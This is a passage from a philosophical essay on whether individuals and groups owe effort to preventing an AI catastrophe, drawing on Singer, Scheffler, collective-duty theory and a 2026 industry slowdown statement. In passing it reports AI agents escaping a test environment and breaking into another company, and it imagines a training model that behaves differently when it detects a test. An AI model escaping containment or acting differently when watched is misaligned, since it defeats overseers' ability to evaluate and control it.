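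It is hard to say which acts help. Nefsky agrees that some causal contributions are superfluous, but she can't separate them from the useful ones by asking whether they made a difference. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that her account fails by the standards she set for it. *What is the point of helping?* argues that her account has bad results in certain cases and may leave us with no reason to help in any.

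Nefsky's view of the duty involved is easier to accept, and it doesn't depend on the rest of her argument. She compares two drivers. Ms. Lavish drives her gas-guzzling SUV along a highway for pleasure nearly every Sunday, often flies on holiday and heats an indoor pool. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, walks or cycles almost everywhere and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. Suppose that one of Green's drives produces as much carbon dioxide as one of Lavish's and gives her as much pleasure. Anyone who weighs each drive separately has to judge the two alike, so if Lavish's drive is wrong, Green's is too. Nefsky finds that absurd. She thinks people have a duty to hold back enough of the time, which Green clearly does.

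For Joyce this would mean doing enough about AI over the years, without having to act on any particular day. How much is enough remains open. Nefsky's verdict on Green also depends on each drive having only a tiny chance of doing harm, and she grants that a fairly high chance of substantial harm would justify a stricter rule. Someone impressed by the figure of 800 lives will answer that an AI catastrophe would be large enough to make up for the small chance.

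### Singer's argument with AI in place of famine

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", prompted by the refugees who were then dying in Bengal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
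3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money to relief.
4. So they ought to give, and go on giving until a further gift would cost them something comparable.

Singer supported the second premise by imagining that he walked past a shallow pond in which a child was drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that he should wade in, even though it would ruin his clothes. He then argued that it makes no moral difference if the child is thousands of miles away or if many other people could help. Singer also offered a weaker principle, under which people may stop helping once they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. His later advice to the public has been much less demanding than either principle.

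Putting AI in place of famine gives this:

1. An AI catastrophe would be extremely bad.
2. If we can make something extremely bad less likely without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. Joyce can make an AI catastrophe less likely by giving her evenings and her spare money.
4. So she ought to give them, and go on giving until a further evening would cost her something comparable.

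Joyce's case changes the second premise, because Singer's passer-by saves the child, whereas Joyce only shifts a probability. Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to remove the duty to help, since someone on the bank should certainly throw a rope that has one chance in ten of reaching the child. But deciding what counts as "comparable" now requires a scale for weighing a certain loss against a small chance of an enormous gain. The obvious scale is expected lives, which sets Joyce's evening with her children against 800 deaths.

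Joyce can't discharge the duty by going once, because going again tomorrow evening would have about the same chance of being decisive. A duty to give to famine relief ends when the giver has become nearly as poor as the people she helps. But nothing Joyce could give up in an evening would be comparable to 800 lives, so she would have to continue until exhaustion made her useless to the campaign. She would probably have to leave nursing too, since few nurses save 800 people in a career.

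### If future generations count

The figure is much higher if it includes people who will exist only if humanity survives. Mogensen (2020), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that philosophers have misjudged what utilitarianism requires of people by concentrating on the duty of the rich to help the poor. (Standard utilitarianism requires us to do whatever produces the most well-being.) If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be $10^{16}$ future lives. Joyce's evening would then be worth one ten-millionth of those, or a billion expected lives, and any duty to give money to the poor would count for almost nothing by comparison.

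That calculation assumes that more happy people make the world better. Many people reject this, and Mogensen argues that rejecting it doesn't make the far future unimportant. Someone might think that an extra happy life makes the world neither better nor worse but that an extra miserable life makes it worse. On this view, so many people are still to come that preventing even a small fraction of miserable lives would matter more than anything we could do for the living. However, there would be little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of later generations, and perhaps a reason not to, because a longer future will almost certainly contain more miserable lives. The case for preventing a deadly AI catastrophe would then rest mainly on the people who are alive now or soon will be.

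Some utilitarians blame the extreme demand on the state of the world. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford calls the present a constant emergency and suggests that morality would ask much less of us if nobody were desperately poor. Mogensen replies with a simple model of economic growth in which everyone in each generation is equally rich. If capital earns 4% a year and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, the best share of output to save for later generations is roughly

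$$\frac{0.04 - 0.001}{0.04} = 97.5\%.$$

More realistic models give lower figures, such as 50%, but that is still a lot to ask of people who face no emergency.

### The demandingness objection

Many readers will take this as proof that something has gone wrong. The demandingness objection holds that a moral principle is mistaken if it asks too much of people. Singer's principle forbids Joyce from ever spending an evening at home, which on this view is evidence against the principle.

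David Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* argues that asking too much of people can't be the basic fault in a theory that judges acts by their results. As Mogensen explains the reasoning, under a morality that lets the rich keep their money, the poor must put up with hunger and malaria, a much heavier burden. On this account, we overlook that burden only because we already assume that people have a stronger claim to keep what they have than to receive help.

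Mogensen thinks this reply fails for the far future, because people who are never born bear no burden. He finds utilitarianism less plausible as a result, though he expects others to disagree. But the 8 billion people who might die because of AI are already alive, so Sobel's point does apply to them. If Joyce stays at home, each of them runs an extra risk of one in ten million, which is about the risk of a short car journey. None of them has a complaint nearly as strong as that of a starving person she refuses to feed. The real disagreement between people who feel bound by the 800 lives and people who don't is over whether 8 billion very small complaints add up to an overwhelming one.

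### Giving one's own life extra weight

In 1982 the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. In Mogensen's simplified version, an act is a duty only if it does best by the sum

$$u_{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{k} \sum u_{\text{others}},$$

where $u$ stands for a person's well-being and $k$ is some number above 1. If $k$ were 100, Joyce could keep her life at the cost of up to 100 strangers' lives, but not more. (Liam Murphy's proposal, that nobody owes more than a fair share of what the whole group should do, sets a different kind of limit.)

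The trouble is that $k$ would have to be very large. Suppose Joyce has forty years left and is awake for sixteen hours a day. A three-hour evening is then about one 78,000th of her remaining waking life. If the evening is worth 800 lives as long as her own, she may keep it only if $k$ is above 62 million. But with a $k$ of 62 million, she could also refuse to run a 1 in 62,000 risk of death to save a thousand people for certain, which is too selfish to be right.

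Mogensen gets a similar result by considering the far future. With $10^{16}$ people to come, Joyce could refuse to die for a cut of one millionth of a percentage point in the risk of extinction only if she valued her own life above the lives of 100 million strangers. If there is even a 1% chance that humanity will spread to other stars and that minds will run on computers, then to be excused from dying for still smaller cuts, she would have to give her own life so much weight that she needn't even risk a drive to the supermarket to save billions of people.

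In *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, Kagan also finds Scheffler's defence of the permission inadequate. Scheffler bases it on the natural independence of the personal point of view. That is a fair description of how people live, but it doesn't determine what $k$ should be. The permission works well enough for ordinary sacrifices, where the numbers are modest. But once an evening is worth hundreds of lives, no value of $k$ is acceptable for both the evening and the rescue.

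### The goods that make lives worth saving

In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Garrett Cullity starts from the reasons we have to save people. We should save them partly so that they can have friendships, bring up children, make music and pursue whatever else makes a life good. If it were wrong to have those things while others were in danger, we would be saving people for the sake of a life that it would be wrong of them to lead. But an interest in doing something wrong doesn't give others a duty to help. Since other people's interest in such lives clearly does give us a duty to help them, it can't be wrong to have friends and raise children while others are in danger.

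This applies well to Joyce. Much of the point of preventing an AI catastrophe is to let people like her keep spending evenings with their children. If morality required everyone to give up those evenings permanently, following it would destroy what it was meant to protect.

But the argument has less bearing on temporary sacrifices. It is coherent to ask firefighters to miss dinner with their families so that other families can have dinner. If five years of campaigning would make the world safe, Cullity's argument would not obviously excuse Joyce from them, even though she could not get back that time with her children. It also does not justify spending that adds little to a life. The argument rules out an unlimited demand but allows a large one, and Cullity himself thinks that well-off people should give away a good deal.

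### Distrusting very small chances

Ignoring every probability below some cut-off, say one in a million, gives strange results, though it is one way to avoid organising one's life around chances of one in ten million. If the campaign had exactly 10,000 possible supporters, each could stay at home on these grounds, and a law that was certain to pass with all of them would fail. What Joyce can ignore also depends on how she divides up her choices. A single evening falls below the cut-off, but fifty evenings a year for ten years add up to about one chance in 20,000, which is above it.

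A better reason for distrust is that hardly anything supports the number. Ten thousand evenings is one fair-sized demonstration. If a single demonstration could take 0.1 percentage points off a 10% risk, a hundred of them would eliminate the risk, which nobody believes. If the law might instead need anything up to 10 million evenings, Joyce's expected difference falls from 800 lives to 0.8. That is still a lot for one evening, but it is a thousand times less, and neither value of $M$ came from evidence.

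*The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024) considers ten ways of escaping the extreme demand and finds an objection to each. It argues that uncertainty probably can't help much, because we would have to be so ignorant that we could do almost nothing to improve the future, and also have no hope of learning more. The essay is right that Joyce isn't that ignorant. But she can believe that her evening does some good on average without believing that it saves 800 people. That gives her a reason to spend some evenings on the campaign. She would have to believe something like the 800 figure before she could be required to spend all of them, and she isn't in a position to believe that.

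### Help or harm

The sum also takes for granted that the campaign makes the world safer. Suppose that Joyce is only 60% confident of this and thinks that otherwise it would do an equal amount of harm. If $q$ is the probability that she is helping, her expected difference is

$$(2q - 1) \times 800,$$

which comes to 160 lives. At 51% it is 16, at 50% it is nothing, and below that she ought to stay at home. So this kind of doubt can reduce the demand a great deal, but it removes it completely only when the considerations balance exactly or point the other way. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* adds that a person who doesn't know whether she is helping seems to acquire a new task, which is to find out.

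Even work on AI safety could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. With chalk she will get higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. Sooner or later an AI system will fail disastrously, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
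3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues offer as a puzzle the argument that we shouldn't make AI safer, because preventing early failures makes the first one that does happen bigger. They think it is surprisingly hard to answer. An optimist can say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They reply that every safety measure relies at some point on fallible people or equipment, and that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. Others would focus on limiting the damage when a failure comes, but Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing the work of a powerful system is harder still. A third group of replies takes later failures into account as well as the first. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, we should obviously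 save the village, even though his first attack will then be a bigger one.

The third group seems to have the strongest case. The second premise ranks outcomes by the first disaster, but what matters is the total harm. The argument also needs each failure to be worse than the last, but a few extra metres make no difference to a climber who is already high enough to die, as Cappelen and colleagues admit in a note. And the argument applies only to measures that work like chalk. Joyce's campaign to slow AI down is more like trying to persuade the climber to come down, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument. Even so, they have identified a real danger. Research that makes systems look safe enough to release or fund may do more harm than good if it speeds up the development of systems that are still dangerous.

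### When one's own life is at stake

Singer's passer-by is in no danger, but an AI catastrophe would endanger Joyce and her children, so part of what she gave to the campaign would be for herself. That seems to weaken the complaint that morality requires her to sacrifice herself for strangers. People accept heavy burdens for their own sake, such as months of chemotherapy, without objecting that prudence is too demanding.

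The more a person can change, the more her own stake in the outcome weakens the complaint that too much is asked of her. One ten-millionth of Joyce's remaining forty years is less than a minute and a half of waking life. Adding her two children, with perhaps seventy years each, brings the total to about six minutes, but the evening takes three hours. Scheffler's permission therefore still favours staying at home, because it lets her give extra weight to the hours she would lose as well as to the minutes she would gain. A company chief who could cut the risk by three percentage points by giving up a year's work is in a different position. If the catastrophe would otherwise come soon and he too had forty years left, he would gain more than a year of life on average, so he could hardly complain that this was too much to ask.

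If a catastrophe could end Joyce's evenings with her children, Cullity's argument gives her more reason to protect those evenings, but also more reason to enjoy them while they last. The argument still rules out a duty to give up everything indefinitely.

Joyce can still distrust the small chance that she will influence the danger, but she can't dismiss the danger itself. By her own estimate, her risk of death is 10%, which isn't small, and anyone who heard that figure from a doctor would take it seriously. Doubt about whether an action helps or harms still applies in full, because a campaign that made things worse would make them worse for her too.

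### What this means for Pavel, Hanna and Joyce

Pavel gets the least help from these limits. His salary pays for some things that make his life go well and others he would barely miss, and Cullity's argument protects only the first kind. Scheffler's permission helps him even less if his work adds to the danger. The formula treats doing harm the same as failing to prevent it, so a $k$ large enough to protect his career would also let him seriously harm strangers for the sake of that career. Whether his leaving would make any difference depends partly on how easily the company could replace him.

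Hanna already spends her working life on the danger, so she has little reason to feel that she owes it her weekends too. But if her method for detecting concealment gives companies the confidence to release systems they would otherwise have held back, her best work could be her most harmful. She can't settle this by working longer hours. Spending a few weeks asking who would use her results, and what they would do after a model passed the test, might well be more useful than writing another paper.

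Joyce has a reason to do something, because her contribution probably helps and requires little of her. Nothing here shows that she has a duty to leave the ward or give up every evening, because such a duty would depend on a number she has no grounds to believe. Nefsky's idea of doing enough over time fits her best, although it leaves unclear whether writing an occasional letter would be enough.

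But giving up an evening could serve Joyce's own interests if enough other campaigners did the same. If 10,000 evenings were sure to pass the law, and 10,000 people agreed to give one each, she would lose three hours and gain, on average, about 234 hours of waking life from the lower risk. She would be foolish to turn down such an agreement, but nobody has offered her one.

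## Duties of a group and each person's share

Nobody has offered Joyce that agreement because no organisation exists that could offer it. The 10,000 people who would each have to give up an evening have no leader or mailing list, and most have never met. Still, it seems natural to say that they ought to work together to get the law passed. If so, they have a collective duty, a duty that falls on several people together and that none could fulfil alone. Philosophers disagree about whether a crowd of strangers can have such a duty.

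### Strangers in a subway car

In 1970 the American philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. She imagined seven strangers in a New York subway car, one of whom starts beating another to death. A passenger who stepped in alone might fail or get hurt. Several together could stop the attack at little risk, but the other five all sit still. Held thought we would blame these passengers as a collection, because any reasonable person could see what they needed to do.

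In another of Held's cases, a building collapses on a man, and three passers-by could free him if they worked together, but they can't agree on a method. She considered them responsible for failing to form a group that could choose a method, but not for failing to carry out any particular rescue, because the right method isn't obvious.

People who fear an AI catastrophe are more like the passers-by than the passengers. Some want a treaty, some want a ban, some want more alignment research, and a fair number think the others' plans would make things worse. By Held's reasoning, they may not be to blame for the lack of a treaty, but they could be to blame for having no way of settling on a plan. Agreeing on one is much harder for them than for three passers-by, who can choose one person to decide within a minute. Organising a million people in forty countries takes years and a lot of money,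 and the attempt may only add another organisation to those that already disagree.

A sceptic could also say that each passenger is to blame for not shouting "Help me hold him!" and that there is no further blame to assign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a continuing dispute over whether a group's responsibility for what it failed to prevent can pass to its members at all.

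### Who holds the duty

The Swedish philosopher Gunnar Björnsson thinks that strangers can share a duty. In his example Alice, Bertha and Claudia all pollute the same lake, and the fish will survive if at least two of them stop. If the other two are going to carry on, Alice can't save the fish. If the other two are going to stop, the fish will live whatever she does. It is therefore hard to say that Alice has a duty of her own to save the fish, and the same is true of Bertha and Claudia. Yet if all three carry on and the fish die, they have plainly failed to do something they ought to have done. Björnsson concludes that the duty belongs to the three of them together. (Each may also have a duty to stop polluting, but that is a different duty.)

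In *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, Björnsson argues that people have a duty to do something if they would reliably do it, in the normal way, provided they cared about what matters as much as we can properly demand. This applies to groups as well as individuals, and a group's members can share a duty without meeting. He points out that we already talk this way when we blame voters for electing corrupt leaders, or people who have long known about greenhouse gases for the state of the climate.

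Stephanie Collins argues in *Group Duties* (2019) that only a group that can make decisions can have duties, and that a group can make decisions only if it has a procedure for making them. Companies and states have one, but "people who are worried about AI" do not. On her view, when we say that such people ought to do something together, we can only mean that each of them has a "coordination duty". Each must take steps towards the group's acting, in response to what the others do, or at least express a willingness to. Björnsson replies in *Group Duties Without Decision-Making Procedures* that both parts of her argument need more support and that her account gets some cases wrong.

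Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), starts from the way people deliberate. Suppose Joyce and a nurse at another hospital each have an evening to spend on one of two campaigns. The better campaign would achieve ten times as much as the other, but neither will achieve anything unless both nurses join it. If Joyce asks "What should I do?", the answer depends on what the other nurse will do, and if Joyce expects her to pick the worse campaign, Joyce should pick it too. If Joyce asks "What should we do?", the answer is obviously to join the better one. Schwenkenbecher thinks that people can have an obligation together, without first forming a new agent, when they have good enough grounds for asking the second question.

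These views differ on who already has a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe. For Collins, the people who fear one have no shared duty to prevent it. Pavel, Hanna and Joyce each have a duty to find others and make it known that they are willing to act, and if an organisation results, it can have duties of its own. For Björnsson, the shared duty may already exist, and it may include people who have never thought about AI but would have if they had cared as much as they should. Schwenkenbecher's view fits Hanna better than Joyce, because Hanna knows dozens of people working on the same problem and has good reason to see it as one they share.

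These accounts largely agree on what the three should do next Monday, which is to talk to one another. They differ over what goes wrong if nobody does. Collins would count many separate, fairly small failures, such as not answering an email. Björnsson could add one enormous failure that everybody shares, but only if enough care would in fact have prevented the catastrophe. If the technical problem is too hard for any amount of care to solve in time, then even the group as a whole had no duty to succeed.

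The philosopher Wringe argues that collective obligations explain some individual obligations but are distinct from them. If he is right, Joyce should write her letter because "we" ought to get the law passed, and she doesn't need to show that her letter will change the result.

### Dividing the work

Suppose the three of them agree to raise $12,000 for a safety campaign. Pavel has $100,000 a year to spare, Hanna $15,000 and Joyce $5,000. An equal split costs them $4,000 each, which is 4% of Pavel's spare money and 80% of Joyce's. If they pay in proportion to what they can spare, Pavel owes $10,000, Hanna $1,500 and Joyce $500. If they pay according to how much each has added to the danger, Pavel owes nearly all of it.

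They could also divide the cost by how much each person benefits. Pavel would again pay the most if they counted benefits from the industry that creates the danger, since he gains the most from it. But if they counted survival as the benefit, all three would gain about the same from the campaign, and the split would again be close to equal.

Countries have argued over similar principles in climate talks for decades. Making those who caused a problem pay seems fair and discourages them from causing more of it. But an AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so Pavel has no damage to compensate anyone for. His main duty as a contributor is to look hard at his own work. Ability seems the better guide to dividing the remaining work, because it is the only one of these principles that assigns work to people who can do it.

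The political philosopher Iris Marion Young worked on a similar problem, the responsibility of shoppers and clothing brands for sweatshops. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They can meet this responsibility only by joining with others. She didn't assign numerical shares, but suggested that people consider their power over the system, the privilege they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning the groups they already belong to that could act.

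Pavel scores high on privilege and has more power than the other two, although he can only object to a training run, not cancel it. He could also sound out several hundred colleagues. Hanna has little power over the companies and some influence on what regulators believe. Her privilege is modest and a little awkward, because nobody would fund her if the danger went away. Joyce has almost no power, and her only benefit from the AI industry may be better scheduling software. She scores well on collective ability because nurses have unions and professional bodies that know how to lobby a government. A motion at a branch meeting may achieve more than a letter she writes alone.

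Young included interest because sweatshop workers have the most to gain from reform and know the most about what needs reforming. Interest is much less useful for AI because a catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone alive, so people hardly differ in their interest in preventing it.

Young also wanted to leave blame out, because she thought accusing people makes them defensive. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that blame can't be left out indefinitely, because someone who ignores a responsibility for ten years has by then done something blameworthy. That seems right, and it makes Young's view less comforting for Pavel than it first appears.

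### When four out of ten do nothing

A person's fair share is what they would have to contribute if everyone who shares the duty did their part. If ten people share ten equal tasks, each person's fair share is one task. Suppose four of the ten people do nothing. What do the other six owe?

Liam Murphy's answer, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), is still one task each. He thinks of helping others as a joint project, and he thinks it unfair for my part of the project to grow because other people won't do theirs. Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska defend taking up the slack, which means doing more than one's fair share because others do less than theirs. On that view the six may owe up to

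$$\frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

tasks each, if they can bear it. Tasks usually come whole, so in practice four people would do two and the other two would do one.

Murphy has a good argument. The four who do nothing still have their duties, and refusing to carry out a duty doesn't transfer it to somebody else. If it did, anyone could add to my duties by neglecting their own. His limit also keeps each person's share definite and fixed, while the rival view can demand far more. If a million people share a duty and only a thousand act, taking up the slack multiplies each one's share by a thousand.

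The argument against Murphy extends Singer's drowning child example. Two people walk past a pond in which two children are drowning. One saves a child, and the other walks off. The rescuer could easily save the second child too, but by Murphy's principle he has done his share and may go home. Murphy accepted this result and suggested that we are horrified by the man's character. That is hard to believe, because most of us think he has to go back in. Karnein's explanation is better. The rescuer has a legitimate complaint against the man who walked off, but leaving the second child to drown would make the child bear the unfairness.

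The defenders of taking up the slack are right when the extra work is light. When it is heavy, the limits that Scheffler and Cullity put on sacrifice apply to it as much as to the original share, so nobody has to accept a thousandfold increase.

This is harder to apply to AI, partly because the tasks may not be separable. Jay Bailey has compared some projects to walls, which get better with each brick, and others to bridges, which are useless until they are finished. Six people who each save one child have done some good even if four children still need help, but six-tenths of a safety law protects nobody. If the four missing tasks are part of a bridge, the six should either do all ten or put their effort into something else. Murphy's limit allows for that, because it caps how much a person must give without tying them to a particular task.

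The reason the four do nothing also matters. If they had broken their legs, Murphy's reasoning would seem to set each remaining person's share at 1.67, since only six people could have complied. Many of those who do nothing about AI have looked into it and sincerely think the danger is negligible. They may be wrong, but they aren't shirking as the man at the pond is, and the six have less reason to resent them.

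Joyce can't tell whether she has done her fair share of preventing an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what all the tasks are. She can make an honest guess at her share and do a bit more than that, as long as the extra work isn't much of a burden.

She can't simply assume that others will let her down, either. *Distributing Collective Obligation*, a paper about what members of a group owe when they can't do their part because others won't do theirs, argues that a reasonable belief that the others will fail isn't enough to satisfy a member's obligation. This is a hard standard, but the reason for it is clear. If ten people each reasonably expect the other nine to do nothing, all ten will stay at home and their expectations will prove correct.

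### "Pacing the Frontier"

A worried engineer like Pavel could easily have believed this about his colleagues. He would have had to revise that belief on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The list that akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. A day later the blogger Zvi gave the total as 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

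According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 4% across the three (reprinted by Zvi). These figures are rough, and employees who did not sign may still share the worry.

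The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Some news reports overstated this as a demand for a slowdown. As The Decoder puts it, the signatories want to be able to brake if they have to. Their stated reason is that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

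This is close to what Held wanted from her three passers-by. The signatories hadn't agreed on a rescue, and they didn't need to. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks survival depends on a slowdown. Zvi believes the drafters left the wording ambiguous on purpose and were right to. Nate Soares thought they had worded it too mildly. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying how much the bridge could improve the commute.

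Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. It was not purely a rank-and-file effort, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). It's hard to say how much of this the statement caused. A week before it came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that alone would have changed some minds.

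Later that month, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

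Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold China back. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law and reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He added, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

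### Why each company waits for the others

Axios describes the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. But the signatories may be in a more hopeful situation called an assurance problem, where each side would rather slow down if it were sure the other would too. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

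| What a company gets | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks the other will slow with probability $p$, slowing is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + 2(1 - p) = p + 2$. It should therefore slow only if $p$ is above two thirds. A company that doesn't want to race can still do so if it thinks there is only an even chance that its rival will slow.

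Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, making it the highest payoff. Racing is then the better choice for every value of $p$, and the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that is certain its rival has slowed down gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing down, so assurance alone is no longer enough. A penalty would help, since a fine worth 2 for racing alone would bring the 5 back down to 3. Inspectors may therefore be enough to solve an assurance problem, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs someone with the power to punish.

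*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states. It puts both games into one category, in which each state prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will exploit it. In another category, both states fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, so they race even though they know it will probably end in ruin.

The companies say they face an assurance problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that meant to cheat would say the same thing, which is why the evaluators matter so much to Amodei's plan. They could report what a company is doing, so its rivals wouldn't have to rely on its promises.

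A slowdown is harder to coordinate among more companies. Suppose that it fails if even one of five companies breaks it. Each company then has to be about 90% sure of each of the others to be two-thirds sure that all four will comply, because $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked every laboratory to pause for six months. Felstead notes that the request got tens of thousands of signatures but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

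Checking is also difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which nobody could detect from a distance. From the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but only if the company lets them look. Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Rivals may doubt whether a firm with a contract of that size would report its client.

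An agreement between competitors to hold back products seems to be the kind of conduct American antitrust law exists to stop, and courts may condemn it without considering the motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Felstead points out that the features that would make companies keep to a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also prove in court that an agreement existed. A company would not face this problem if it slowed down on its own or because Congress ordered it to. An order from Congress seems by far the simplest way to avoid the problem.

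Critics of Amodei's plan worry instead that it would favor the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative predicts a cartel that would shut out newcomers. They are right that the leader has the most to gain from an agreement that freezes everyone's position, but that is a reason for a public body to write the rules rather than for having none. The magazine quotes Amodei himself as saying that regulation works best because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

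A company that says "We will slow down if the others do" may be sincere, but it still has things to do in the meantime. It can let inspectors in, publish the conditions under which it would stop, lobby for a law that binds it too, and even slow down a little by itself. Anthropic's six-week delay is small for a company that wants the whole industry to go slower, but it shows that "nobody can move first" is an exaggeration. Pavel is in a similar position. He may be right that refusing to work on the next model would achieve nothing if he did it alone. Signing a statement with a thousand others would be a much smaller sacrifice, and it would show a colleague who may have been waiting for others that he is willing to act.

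### Supporting roles

If the duty belongs to a group, its members don't all have to do the same thing, and most of them won't do anything that looks like saving the world. Dixon-Luinenburg, the nurse who decided not to preach heroic responsibility on her ward, defended taking a supporting role in "The Importance of Sidekicks". She wanted to help with someone else's project more than she wanted to lead one. Other people in the circles around LessWrong had made her feel that this was a defect and that she owed it to the world to become more ambitious, and she had thought about leaving. She allowed that there may be too few heroes, but she was certain that too few capable people were helping them. The post drew more than 200 comments, including an endorsement and an apology from Yudkowsky.

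Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose Hanna works fifty hours a week and spends fifteen of them on grant reports, invoices and travel. An assistant who took over ten of those hours would raise her research time from 35 hours to 45. If the assistant did the same for three more researchers like her, the four would gain 40 hours of research a week. Hiring a fifth researcher with the same administrative work would add only 35.

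The same goes for Joyce, who will never testify at a hearing about AI but could look after the children of someone who does. Neither Young's criteria nor the argument about fair shares makes that a lesser contribution, provided the campaign needs it.

Someone in a supporting role has to choose whom to support, and that choice carries most of the risk. If a researcher's results mainly help companies release dangerous systems sooner, an excellent assistant makes things worse by helping that researcher work more efficiently. People in supporting roles therefore can't leave all the thinking to the person they support.

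A division of labour without anyone in charge also leaves gaps. If a hundred people each pick what they are good at, many of them will probably pick the same things, and some dull but necessary job will go undone. A gap is worse when each person believes that somebody else has already filled it, because then nobody notices it.

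## How shared responsibility leaves nobody acting

Forty people at Pavel's company can see the same dashboard, and one morning it shows that a model in training behaves differently whenever it detects a test. By evening nobody has reported it. None of them is lazy or wicked, and several worry about exactly this kind of behavior.

One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. Each of the forty may have left the report to the other thirty-nine. Or they may have seen that their colleagues were calm and decided that the result must be harmless. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Everyone has private doubts but takes the others' calm as a sign that they have none. It is also possible that reporting such results is no one's job, and that nobody could trace any harm the model later did to a particular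 person's failure. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this difficulty "the problem of many hands".

The remedy depends on the cause. An engineer who has left the report to others needs to hear that nobody has made one. If her colleagues' calm has reassured her, she needs to hear that they are uneasy too. Neither message will help much if it is unclear who has the authority to stop the run.

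### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Researchers have since questioned that account. Commentators blamed moral decay and city life, but two psychologists suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested this by putting each of 72 students alone in a small room to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. One voice, which had earlier mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and cut out after about two minutes. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The table covers the 52 women in the main comparison.

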